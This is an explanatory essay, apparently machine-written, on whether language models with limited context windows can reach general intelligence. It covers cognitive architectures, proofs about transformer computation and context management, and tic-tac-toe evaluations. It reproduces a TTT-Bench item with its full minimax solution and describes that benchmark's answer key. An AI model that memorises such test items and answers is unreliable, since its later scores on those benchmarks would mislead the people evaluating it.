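# Can a language model with a short context window reach general intelligence, or does it need added memory, planning and tools?

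## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a piece of text is likely to continue. LLMs drive chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and also programs that write software or carry out research with little supervision. An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and ordinary use does not change the network. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the full breadth of human intellectual ability. Some people expect a good enough LLM to be an AGI. Others hold that an LLM lacks necessary parts: a lasting memory, a way to plan, tools, or the ability to keep learning. Researchers were arguing over the parts of a mind decades before LLMs existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

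### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 words in English.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers of the network, which combine them using the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. One run through the layers is a forward pass. It yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given everything in the window:

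P(next token | all tokens so far)

A small program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-word answer takes about 670 runs. A mechanism called attention gives some earlier tokens more influence than others. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* gives the example of the prompt "The capital of France is", where "capital" and "France" matter most and "Paris" is the likely next word.

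A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but every token the model has written becomes input to the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. This written working is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models produce a lot of it before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills it as output. A bare model is an LLM with its context window and written reasoning, but with no stored memory, no tools and no program around it except the loop that generates text.

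None of this changes the weights. IBM's *What is LLM inference?* describes running a model as "a read-only, forward-only process". An answer can therefore draw only on the weights and the text in the window, and what a user typed last week is in neither unless a program puts it back in the window. The same is true within a single conversation. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the application sends the whole exchange to the model again at every turn. Carrying information from one conversation to the next requires storage. For example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes a note, which the application inserts before the user's first message on Thursday. The network is the same on both days, but on Thursday it also has the note to work from.

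### How short is a short window?

The window has to hold the response as well as the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and long reasoning therefore takes up room too. When GPT-4 came out in early 2023, its standard window held about 8,000 tokens. That is about 20 pages, based on the figure of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Windows in late 2026 are more than a hundred times larger, with 1,050,000 tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, or fifty hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

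Few conversations come near that. An agent, meaning a model and its surrounding software working on a task over many steps, can reach it quickly, because every file it opens and every search result takes up space. Fifty hours of reading is also little compared with what a doctor or an engineer learns in a year on the job. A window of any size is therefore short when the material that may turn out to matter doesn't fit in it. The usable length may also be less than the advertised length, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

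### Memory and decision in cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design, meant to serve for any task, that combines separate parts such as memories, perception, action and a procedure for choosing the next step. Two of the best known are Soar, which began in Allen Newell's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, and ACT-R, which grew out of the psychologist John Anderson's theory of memory. According to John Laird, who has long led the work on Soar, ACT-R's builders mainly want to model human behaviour, while Soar's mainly want to build capable agents (*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022).

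Both systems run on productions, rules that pair a condition with an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the classic example of a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Soar keeps its rules in procedural memory, its store of skills. Semantic memory holds facts about the world, and episodic memory holds snapshots of the agent's past experiences. Working memory holds the agent's current perceptions, its goals, and its latest conclusions. Stored facts and episodes affect reasoning only after the agent retrieves them into working memory.

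Soar then runs a cycle of five phases, which *Score* (2023), a paper about a rule engine for another system, lists as input, elaboration, decision, application and output. In the input phase, Soar receives new perceptions. In the elaboration phase, it fires every rule whose conditions match working memory, adding inferences and proposing actions, until no more rules can fire. It then picks one action, applies it by changing working memory, and sends any commands to the outside world. In models of human behaviour, one cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

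Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no action, propose several with no grounds for choosing, or settle on one that it does not know how to carry out. It then opens a subproblem, runs the same cycle inside it until a result appears, and compiles the steps that produced the result into a new rule. The next time the situation comes up, the rule applies at once. Laird points out that neither architecture has a separate module for planning. Planning comes out of many small cycles, which is a reason to doubt the argument that an LLM needs a "planning module" because minds have one.

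ACT-R has a far smaller working memory. It consists of a fixed set of buffers that each hold at most one chunk, a small bundle of related facts, and the rules can use only what is in the buffers, as *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) sets out. Everything else is in a long-term store, where each chunk has an activation that rises with recent and frequent use and makes retrieval more likely. Because the buffers are so small, ACT-R models depend heavily on retrieval, constantly putting intermediate results into the long-term store and fetching them back. The buffers hold far less than a million-token window, but ACT-R's designers did not regard their size as an obstacle to modelling human thought.

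Sumers and colleagues write that these systems became less popular in AI because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only in domains that logical statements could describe. An LLM avoids both problems because it accepts any text and has learned from its training data what text usually follows other text. Sumers and colleagues therefore treat it as a new kind of production system. An old rule rewrote one string as another, whereas an LLM given the string X assigns a probability to each possible continuation Y.

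The CoALA framework puts a language model at the centre of an architecture with Soar's four kinds of memory (working, procedural, semantic and episodic). Working memory is a set of variables that the surrounding program keeps between calls to the model. The program builds each prompt from some of these variables and stores the model's output in them. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. In each cycle, the agent may retrieve stored text and reason about it to propose and evaluate possible actions. It then executes one, which may be an action in the world or a write to long-term memory. In CoALA's example of a shopping assistant, semantic memory holds a list of goods for sale and episodic memory holds a record of each customer's purchases. The assistant looks up the record before it suggests anything and adds the new exchange afterwards, but it may not edit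 the stock list or its own code. An agent can have far fewer parts. ReAct, a design from 2022, has no semantic or episodic memory and alternates one step of written reasoning with one action.

CoALA is a way of describing agents, and it leaves open whether an agent with all the parts does better than one with few. Later work suggests that its labels are rather loose. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with those of dozens of recent agent systems. They note that "memory" may mean a saved checkpoint, a log, a searchable store, the current window or a library of skills, which behave quite differently. They found many of the old mechanisms in modern agents, often because builders had arrived at them independently. They did not find some combinations, including Soar's full sequence of impasse, isolated subproblem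 and compiled solution. They do not claim that adding this sequence would improve performance, and no second person has yet checked their classification.

### Two proposals from 2023

In the spring of 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user supplied a goal, and the program had the model divide it into subgoals, search the web, judge its own results and try again. AutoGPT accomplished little of practical use, but it prompted much thought about what kind of system the model and the program formed together.

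Beren Millidge described a language model with added memory and code as a computer. The model is the processor, the context window is the RAM (the small, fast memory a processor works on directly), an external store of text is the disk, and the code that strings the model's calls together is the software. Millidge took the comparison seriously because plain-language instructions can express the operations of any digital computer, so a model that follows instructions and has a store to read and write could in theory run any program. Engineers building agents had arrived at this layout without aiming for it, which Millidge took as a sign that it is natural.

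| Role | Soar | Language agent in CoALA | Millidge's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present situation | Working memory | Variables kept between calls, some of them copied into the window | RAM |
| Past events | Episodic memory | Records of earlier steps | Disk |
| Facts | Semantic memory | Stored text, including the agent's own conclusions | Disk |
| Skills | Procedural memory | Weights and program code | Processor and software |
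| Choice of the next step | Decision cycle | Decision cycle | Software |

Millidge also said that the comparison fails on reliability. A processor instruction has one correct result and almost never fails, whereas a prompt such as "Summarise this text" has many acceptable results, and a model may return a poor one. Errors accumulate when calls are chained. If each of 100 calls is right 99 percent of the time, and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole chain is right only about 37 percent of the time. Millidge therefore expected progress to depend as much on more reliable models and some form of error correction as on bigger memories.

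Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for some twenty years, compared an LLM to a person with superb automatic command of language but no episodic memory and no executive function, which is the capacity to set goals, notice failure and stop to think. In an ordinary chat, the human user fills these gaps by setting the aim, judging the answer and deciding what to ask next. AutoGPT and similar systems gave those jobs to a program, and Herd called the result a language model cognitive architecture. Herd's main argument was that the added parts strengthen one another. Retrieval keeps the context window filled with relevant material, which improves the system's decisions, including decisions about what to retrieve. Herd also thought that small teams could afford to experiment with the surrounding code, and that a system that plans in English would be easier to inspect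 and steer.

Herd wrote, as a supporting point, that a model alone gets a single forward pass to decide and cannot pause to consider. That is now out of date, because reasoning models write out long deliberations before they answer, with no outside program prompting each step. Herd's point about episodic memory still stands, because written reasoning is lost once it leaves the context window unless something saves it.

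### Four claims that sound alike

The boldest position is that a language model needs no added memory, planning or tools. Sumers and colleagues imagine a distant successor to GPT-4 that could keep its entire history in a very long context window and list, simulate and evaluate its options there in writing. A still later model might do all of that inside the network and write down only the action. They thought both cases unlikely in the near term, though they expected longer windows to make separate long-term memory less important.

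A more modest position is that a model can reach general intelligence if it has a simple loop and some general tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code and a folder of files. A system that can write to a file has long-term memory, even if nobody set out to design one. The model's own output determines what goes into the file and when to open it again. This system is easy to mistake for the bare model because it adds so little software.

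People who think designed modules are necessary want those decisions built into the program. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small game world, does this with code that scores every stored event for recency, importance and relevance to the moment, then puts the highest-scoring events into the prompt. Neither of the 2023 proposals claimed that such modules were indispensable. Herd expected them to be a quick route to more capable systems but allowed that larger models might overtake them.

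Another view is that no amount of software around a frozen network is enough for general intelligence. In one version, the network is the wrong kind and must be replaced, as in Yann LeCun's well-known 2022 design, which centres on a learned model of the world. In another version, the network can stay, but its weights must keep changing with experience, because a stored note changes what the model reads but not how it processes any given text. Soar's compiled rules, by contrast, become part of its procedural memory. The nearest equivalent for an LLM is further training during use, which Sumers and colleagues describe as costly.

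People often use evidence for one of these positions to support another. If a memory module raises an agent's score, it helps that model at that task, but a stronger model might not need it. It is as common to make the opposite mistake and treat a model's success with few aids as evidence that it needs none. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with the game *Pokémon FireRed* even when their harness, the software around the model, supplied extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that passed along only screenshots. This counts against the need for elaborate game-specific aids, but it doesn't show that a bare model is enough, because Fable 5 still had a harness. In another game, *Slay the Spire*, a persistent set of files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved that of the older Opus 4.8. This is evidence against the view that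 external memory will become unnecessary as models improve, though one game is thin evidence.

### What "can" means

"Can a language model do this?" may be a question about whether any setting of the weights would do it. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, so a network of modest size could store the right move for each, and in that sense an LLM can play perfectly. Some limits apply whatever the weights are, because a fixed context window can hold only finitely many different texts.

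A proof that suitable weights exist does little to show whether training will reliably find them. A model learns from text and from rewards for good answers, and what it learns may work on familiar inputs but fail on unusual ones. Most measured failures of LLMs are of this kind, so they are weak evidence about what is possible in principle.

Much of the practical case for separate memory is about cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, or 20 cents per million when the system can reuse its stored computation from an earlier request. An agent that takes 1,000 steps with half a million tokens in the window at each step processes 500 million input tokens. That costs $4,000 at the full rate or $100 at the reduced rate, before any charge for output. Keeping everything in the window is possible, and perhaps even effective, but fetching only the right 5,000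 tokens at each step would cost $40 at the full rate.

### What would count as general intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition considers only the agent's success, regardless of what the system contains. The hard cases for an LLM are then environments where the interaction is longer than its context window, or whose rules do not appear in its training data, and the argument depends on whether the model can learn from experience.

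OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An employer does not care whether such a system stores its knowledge of last month's meeting in its weights, its context window or a database. Under this definition, we should therefore judge the whole product rather than the model alone, and price and reliability become the main considerations.

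Another approach is to list human mental abilities and check whether the machine has each one, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have turned into a score. Any such list should include forming lasting new memories. A bare model of any size fails that item because it stores nothing. Whether an agent with a folder of notes passes depends on whether the folder is part of the agent. Sumers and colleagues suggest deciding this by who controls the information. A copy of Wikipedia that only the agent can edit counts as its memory, while the public Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, belongs to its environment. By that rule, a private folder of notes is memory. Someone who wants the knowledge to be in the network itself will reject the rule, and benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement.

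## What a model with a fixed context window can compute

A language model has some provable limits that hold whatever its weights are. They arise because its forward pass has a fixed number of layers and its context window has a fixed size.

### The limit of one forward pass

Each layer of the network processes all the tokens at once, but it needs the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another, and this limit is the same for easy and hard questions.

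Theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. The gates may take majority votes, so these circuits can multiply two numbers or sort a list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰.

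Tracking a long series of changes appears to lie outside the class. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps: first and fourth, second and third, and so on. Working out the final order is a case of simulating a finite-state machine, and a single pass cannot do this for lists of every length. A single pass also cannot always determine whether a route leads from one point to another through a network of one-way streets. A model with enough layers may handle ten swaps or a hundred, since the proofs rule out only a single model that works for any number.

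The limits on a single pass also depend on the assumption that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than certain larger classes. Most theorists believe this, but such beliefs can be wrong. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another long-standing assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The limits on a single pass do not depend on that hypothesis.

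### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new pass then needs only the latest order and the next swap. The model now makes at least a thousand sequential passes for a thousand swaps, even though the network is no deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this writing is worth. Their yardstick is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's simplified model of a computer, which has a finite table of rules and a tape divided into cells. At each step the machine reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and enters a new internal state. With enough tape and time, it can calculate anything that a computer program can. For an input of n tokens and a chain of thought of t(n) tokens, they proved that

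TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in about t(n) steps on inputs of length n, some transformer can solve it by writing about t(n) tokens. A Turing machine can also reproduce anything a transformer does while writing about t(n) tokens, and it needs only about t(n) + log n cells of tape to do so.

To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine, recording details that include the symbol written and the direction of the move. To read the current cell, the transformer must look back to the last time the machine was there. The machine's position is the sum of its moves, but attention produces averages, so a sum of 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/50 after fifty. They slightly alter the network's normalisation step to cancel the denominator, which lets attention match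 equal positions wherever they occur in the text.

A very short chain of thought hardly helps. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, to about 20 tokens for a million-token prompt, a transformer still cannot solve the street problem (again under standard assumptions), and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that becomes solvable. A chain about as long as the input is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, including one that tracks the cups. For an input of n tokens, a chain of about n² tokens lets a transformer search the street network. If the chain's length can be any polynomial in n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

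The proof assumes that every new token can attend to all the text so far, however long, and that the precision of the network's numbers rises slowly as the text grows. Neither is true of a deployed model, so writing out intermediate steps makes up for its fixed depth only while the text fits in its context window.

### Why a bounded window makes a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Its next state depends only on its current state and the next piece of input. Schuurmans (2023) noted in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that any deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. A model is deterministic if the same text in its window always yields the same next token, for instance because the software always picks the most probable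 one.

The text in the window serves as the automaton's state. If two different histories leave the same text there, the model continues both the same way. If the exact contents of the window recur and no new input arrives, the model loops forever.

A model with a fixed context window has a finite but enormous number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 tokens, it has 100,000^4,096, or 10^20,480, possible window contents, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe needs at most one state for each of the game's 5,478 positions, so a shortage of states cannot be the reason a language model loses at it.

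The window looks much smaller when measured as storage. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so 4,096 tokens carry at most about 68,000 bits, or 8.5 kilobytes. A million tokens carry at most about two megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. A bare model can retain no more exact information than its window holds about everything that has happened since its training ended.

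### Giving the model a memory

Schuurmans then connected a language model to a memory of unlimited size and asked whether the combination could run any algorithm. He used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. He tried to make the system imitate U(15,2), a Turing machine with only 15 internal states and two tape symbols. U(15,2) is universal, meaning that it can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape, so a system that can imitate it can, in principle, run any program.

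The memory is a dictionary of named values, with an entry for each tape cell in use, one for the machine's position on the tape, and one for the next prompt. Each of the 15 states has its own prompt, which starts with worked examples and ends with a small conditional instruction.

Suppose that the machine is in state A at cell 42, which contains a 0. The rule for this case is to write 0, move right and enter state B. One cycle then goes as follows:

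1. The program fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the symbol from cell 42.
2. The model evaluates the condition ("if the symbol is 1, then...") and returns a short line of text that contains the right set of commands.
3. A parser picks out the commands. It stores 0 in cell 42, raises the position to 43 and makes the prompt for state B the next one.

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right output each time. Because the model was set to choose the most probable token, each prompt always produces the same output, so the 29 checks cover a computation of any length. Beren Millidge's point about errors building up over a long chain of calls does not apply here, because every prompt the model can receive has been tested.

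Other language models that Schuurmans tried failed the test. Even Flan-U-PaLM, which passed, could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so Schuurmans had to write the prompts without one.

An obvious objection to the result is that the surrounding code performs much of the computation. The code finds the right cell, writes to it and tracks a position that may grow without limit, while the model only selects which of two short texts to copy. Schuurmans anticipated this and restricted each parsing step to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so the code could not run a hidden algorithm of its own. The model's role is still very small, because any finite controller that follows the 29 rules, such as a lookup table with 29 rows, would do just as well.

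### Replacing the parsers with a queue

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) gives a second proof, which needs neither the dictionary nor the parsers. It keeps all the text in one string. At each step, the model reads the first two symbols and adds its output to the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol, so the string works as a queue. The logician Hao Wang studied such systems, called Lag systems, in 1963 and showed that they are universal.

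If the model copies each symbol it reads, the string keeps cycling unchanged. To imitate a Turing machine, the model marks one symbol to show the machine's position and state, and alters the symbols next to it as they pass. The window shows each symbol together with the one after it, so moving the mark one symbol to the left is easy, but moving it to the right takes a roundabout procedure. For a string of n symbols, a move to the left takes 2n calls to the model and a move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With only 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

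Schuurmans and colleagues translated U(15,2) into 2,027 rules of this kind, put them all in a standing prompt and checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Sixteen of the rules have the model produce two symbols instead of the usual one. These are necessary because without them, every step would remove one symbol and add one, so the string could never grow and the system's memory would be limited to the length of its input.

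"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" describes the model as unaided, which is debatable. A program still attaches the list of rules to every call and moves the window along. It also adds the output to the end of the string, although the model was trained to continue directly from the text it has just read. Ordinary chat software doesn't do this. The memory is simpler than in the 2023 design, but it is still outside the window.

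### Different ways to manage the context

If the memory outside the window matters so much, the rule that governs it should matter too. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed model as a system of three fixed parts, (T, D, C). T is the transformer, with a window of N tokens and numbers of fixed precision. D is the rule that picks a token from T's probabilities. C is the context manager, which stores text and chooses what goes into the window. With r for the stored text and w for the window, each step works like this:

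w = C_w(r), next token = D(T(w)), new r = C_r(next token, r)

C has to be simple for the analysis to be informative. If C could run Python programs, the system could compute anything even if T were useless. Cui and colleagues therefore limit C to storing text in a queue and making small, fixed changes to it, with only a constant amount of additional memory.

One kind of manager has the model summarise the text when the window is nearly full, replaces the text with the summary, and reads on. The system cannot recover anything the summary leaves out. Today's coding agents use a version of this called compaction. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system is no more powerful than a Turing machine with constant workspace, which makes it a finite automaton again. Their proof simulates the system with a machine that reads the input once, from left to right, and never holds more of it than fits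 in one window.

Such a system cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. The task is to recognize inputs of the form x#x, where x is any string of zeros and ones and # marks the middle. When the system reaches the #, it must have retained x exactly, because any digit of the second copy might differ. There are 2^m strings of m digits. Once that number exceeds the number of possible window contents, two different strings must leave the same text in the window, and the system will give the same answer for a match and a mismatch. With 10^20,480 possible contents, this happens by the time x is about 68,000 digits long. In practice it would happen with much shorter strings, since no model writes summaries that use every available bit. Checking palindromes and adding binary numbers of any length are impossible for the same reason.

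The appending manager is again a queue, and it adds exactly one token for each token that leaves. Cui and colleagues show that it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with a tape proportional to the length of the input. It can compute no more than this because the string's length stays constant. To show that it can compute this much, they combine the 2024 construction with a proof that some transformer can compute any given function of two tokens. A window of two tokens is therefore enough if the vocabulary suits the task. This system can check x#x by going round the string as often as necessary and marking off one matching pair of digits at a time.

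For a manager that reads and writes an unlimited memory, the paper relies on the 2023 simulation, which gives Turing-completeness. It notes that Schuurmans tested a real model's behaviour and did not prove how a transformer produces it. The paper concludes that context management affects the power of the whole system more than the transformer does. The proofs support this for problems of unlimited size, since a transformer with a two-token window and a queue can solve problems that the largest model with a summariser cannot.

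### A window that grows with the problem

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the number of weights and their precision constant but allow a longer window for a longer input. If s(n) is the length of the window for an input of n tokens, and s(n) is at least n, they prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

A transformer with a window of about s(n) tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) cells of tape. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens and computing each new one from them. The transformer can in turn simulate the Turing machine by using its window as a queue that holds the tape. Attention reads the oldest token in the window, which is always the same distance back, and the model writes its replacement at the other end. After writing s(n) tokens, the model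 has gone over the whole tape once.

Earlier proofs needed a window as long as the entire computation, while this one needs a window only as long as the workspace, which can be much smaller. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the current position takes up little room, but a solution may need an enormous number of moves. A model that keeps only the current position in its window can work on the puzzle indefinitely. However, it must write about t(n) × s(n) tokens for a computation that takes t(n) steps and a workspace of size s(n).

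Li and Wang define Turing-completeness differently from Cui and colleagues. Li and Wang call a transformer design Turing-complete if, for any Turing machine, one set of weights can simulate that machine on inputs of every length. The window can be as long as each input requires, and only the window and a formula for encoding positions change. Cui and colleagues require a single system, with a single window fixed in advance, to handle every input. They count a transformer with a longer window as a different transformer, so in their view Li and Wang's theorem describes a family of machines and the resources needed for each input length.

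The two theorems are compatible because Li and Wang count the window as memory, which the user can extend, while Cui and colleagues count it as part of the machine. The results coincide for a two-token window with a one-token queue and a window as long as the input, which both have the power of a Turing machine with a tape of length n. The string that serves as the tape lies outside the window in the first system and inside it in the second. Cui and colleagues' stricter definition seems more apt for a deployed model, because users cannot lengthen the window when a task needs it.

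| What happens to long text | What the system can still reach | Power | Can it check x#x for every x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces it | At most one windowful | Finite automaton (constant space) | No |
| It passes through a queue, one token in for each token out | A string as long as the input | Turing machine with a tape of length n | Yes |
| It passes through a queue that may grow | A string of any length | Any Turing machine | Yes |
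| A program stores it in read-write memory | Everything stored | Any Turing machine | Yes |
| The window grows to length s(n) | The last s(n) tokens | Turing machine with a tape of length s(n) | Yes |

A model can carry out some steps of such a computation without writing them as text. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token, and each round can replace one written step. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, start from Li and Wang's queue and prove that L rounds per token reduce both the number of written tokens and the length of the window by a factor of L. With eight rounds, a simulation that used an 8,000-token window and a million written tokens would need a 1,000-token window and 125,000 written tokens. The window can shrink because the network stores a separate set of intermediate results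 for each round, so each position holds eight sets instead of one.

Zhou and Lu assume that the input is already in that store, in the right arrangement, and they don't count the work of putting it there. They also suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because ordinary training corrects the tokens a model writes, and this one would write a token only every L steps. Still, the construction shows that a chain of thought is one of several ways to get more consecutive steps out of a fixed network. Li and Wang mention another, from a 2025 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve the street problem without writing anything if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

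### How much the finite limit matters

Like a language model with a fixed context window, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no connection to anything else is a finite automaton, with about 2 to the power of 128 billion states. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, describe an ordinary computer as universal "within its available resources", and by that standard a language model with a large enough store of text is universal too. A brain can also hold only a finite amount of information, so if being a finite automaton ruled out intelligence in an LLM, it would rule it out in people. The better argument is that the window is too small for what a long job requires, which doesn't depend on the theory of infinite tapes.

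The result about summaries also assumes that the system sees each part of the input once, whereas an agent can open a file again. Rereading helps a great deal in practice, although in theory a machine with constant workspace remains a finite automaton even if it can move back and forth over its input. An agent that can request any line of a file by number can compare two copies line by line, with only the two lines and a counter in its context. A 20-digit counter takes up a few tokens and covers more lines than any disk could hold. The agent can therefore solve the x#x problem if it counts correctly and continues to the end. If it can also write files, it has the read-write memory of the 2023 construction, up to the capacity of the disk.

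Universality also requires only a very simple model. The queue construction of Schuurmans and colleagues would work just as well with a four-gram model, a lookup table of short symbol sequences of the kind people used to predict text long before neural networks. Nobody would expect general intelligence from that table, even though it can run any program when given a growing queue.

Lewandowski and colleagues went further and tested networks that had not been trained. They first shortened the list to 1,857 rules and showed that Llama 4, a model with public weights, could carry out all of them. Then they froze small networks with random weights and trained only an encoder, which turns each of the 249 symbols into numbers for the network, and a decoder, which turns the network's output back into symbols. With the trained encoder and decoder, the random networks carried out all 1,857 rules. This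 worked for three types of network, and once the networks were 64 numbers wide, it worked in every run, with 30 random starting points.

These networks had helpers that were trained on the same rules the experiment was meant to demonstrate. But the encoder processes one symbol at a time, so the random network must combine the two symbols of each rule. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the ability to compute exists before training, and that training makes it accessible through ordinary language, a property they call programmability.

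They also argue that failures on reasoning tests are not evidence of a computational limit, since for any computable behaviour there is some prompt that would produce it. This is true, but the prompt might have to be a complete program, written by someone who had already solved the problem. For general reasoning, Li and Wang suggest Levin's universal search, which a transformer of constant size could run. The search tries all possible programs and is, up to a constant factor, as fast as the best program for the job. But that factor doubles with every bit in the length of the best program, so for a program of only 1,000 bits it is about 10^301. A useful system has to find good methods much faster than that, and only experiments can show whether training produces such a system.

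## Tic-tac-toe: what language models get wrong and what helps

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking squares on a 3×3 grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. The game is a good test of how a language model chooses a move because it rules out most other explanations for failure. The whole position fits in a few dozen tokens, so the context window can hold everything the model needs. A short program can find the best moves in every position, so judging the model's play doesn't depend on opinion. The best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw.

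The program uses minimax, which plays out every continuation and works backwards from the results. It scores a finished game as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value V of an unfinished position s depends on the positions s′ that the next move can lead to:

V(s) = the highest V(s′), if it is my turn

V(s) = the lowest V(s′), if it is my opponent's turn

The second line assumes that the opponent will always choose whatever is worst for me.

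### A position with a fork

The following position comes from *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 412 questions about tic-tac-toe and three related games. Alice plays X, Bob plays O, and it is Bob's turn. The letters on the right label the squares.

```
X  O  X        A  B  C
X  .  .        D  E  F
O  .  .        G  H  I
```

Neither player can win with a single move. Four squares are free, so the game can continue in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, with the last square always forced. Minimax examines all 24 and reaches these values:

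| Bob's move | What Alice can do | Value for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| E | She must take H to block B-E-H, and neither side can then force a win | 0 |
| F | She can take any square, and Bob has an answer to each | 0 |
| H | If she takes E, Bob wins at I. If she takes I, Bob wins at E. If she takes F, he can win at either | +1 |
| I | She must take H to block G-H-I, and neither side can then force a win | 0 |

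Playing H gives Bob a fork, meaning he has two threats and Alice can block only one. To find it, Bob has to think three moves ahead: his own move, Alice's reply and his winning move. Mishra and colleagues report that most models chose E, which stops Alice from making her own fork but gives up a certain win.

On the questions about the ordinary board, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.9 percent, with one attempt per question. Smaller models did best when they could win immediately, worse when they had to block, and worst when they had to find a fork.

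These scores are slightly rough because the answer key does not come from minimax. It accepts a winning move if there is one, then a block, then a fork. In another of the benchmark's examples, Alice holds A and H, Bob holds B and C, and the key accepts only G and I. D also wins for Alice, though it takes longer, so a model that chose it would lose the point despite being right. After D, Bob must reply at G and Alice must block him at E, which gives her two threats.

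### Tests from 2023 to 2025

The earliest results were poor. Liga and Pasetto (2023), in *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 play four games each against minimax. The models lost 11 of the 12 games, and Claude 2 drew the other. Several other models, including Llama 2 70B, could not follow the instructions well enough to play. Liga and Pasetto also asked the models to list, after every move, the rows that each side could still complete. Models that made more accurate lists did not last longer, which suggests that they were not using the lists to choose their moves, though 12 games are too few to be sure.

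Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, found a similar gap between explaining the game and playing it. The GPT models they tested could describe the best strategy when asked, but GPT-4o, moving first against an opponent that chose squares at random, won at most 92 percent of its games. The minimax algorithm won 99.6 percent.

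Some early failures had more to do with the format of the test. Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, ran 2,310 matches of tic-tac-toe and two larger games. When the prompt listed the occupied squares, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 89 percent of the tic-tac-toe games in which it moved first. When the prompt showed a picture of the board instead, it made so many illegal moves that it forfeited about half its games. The prompts also told the models to reply with a move and no commentary, so they could not make up for the network's fixed depth by reasoning in writing.

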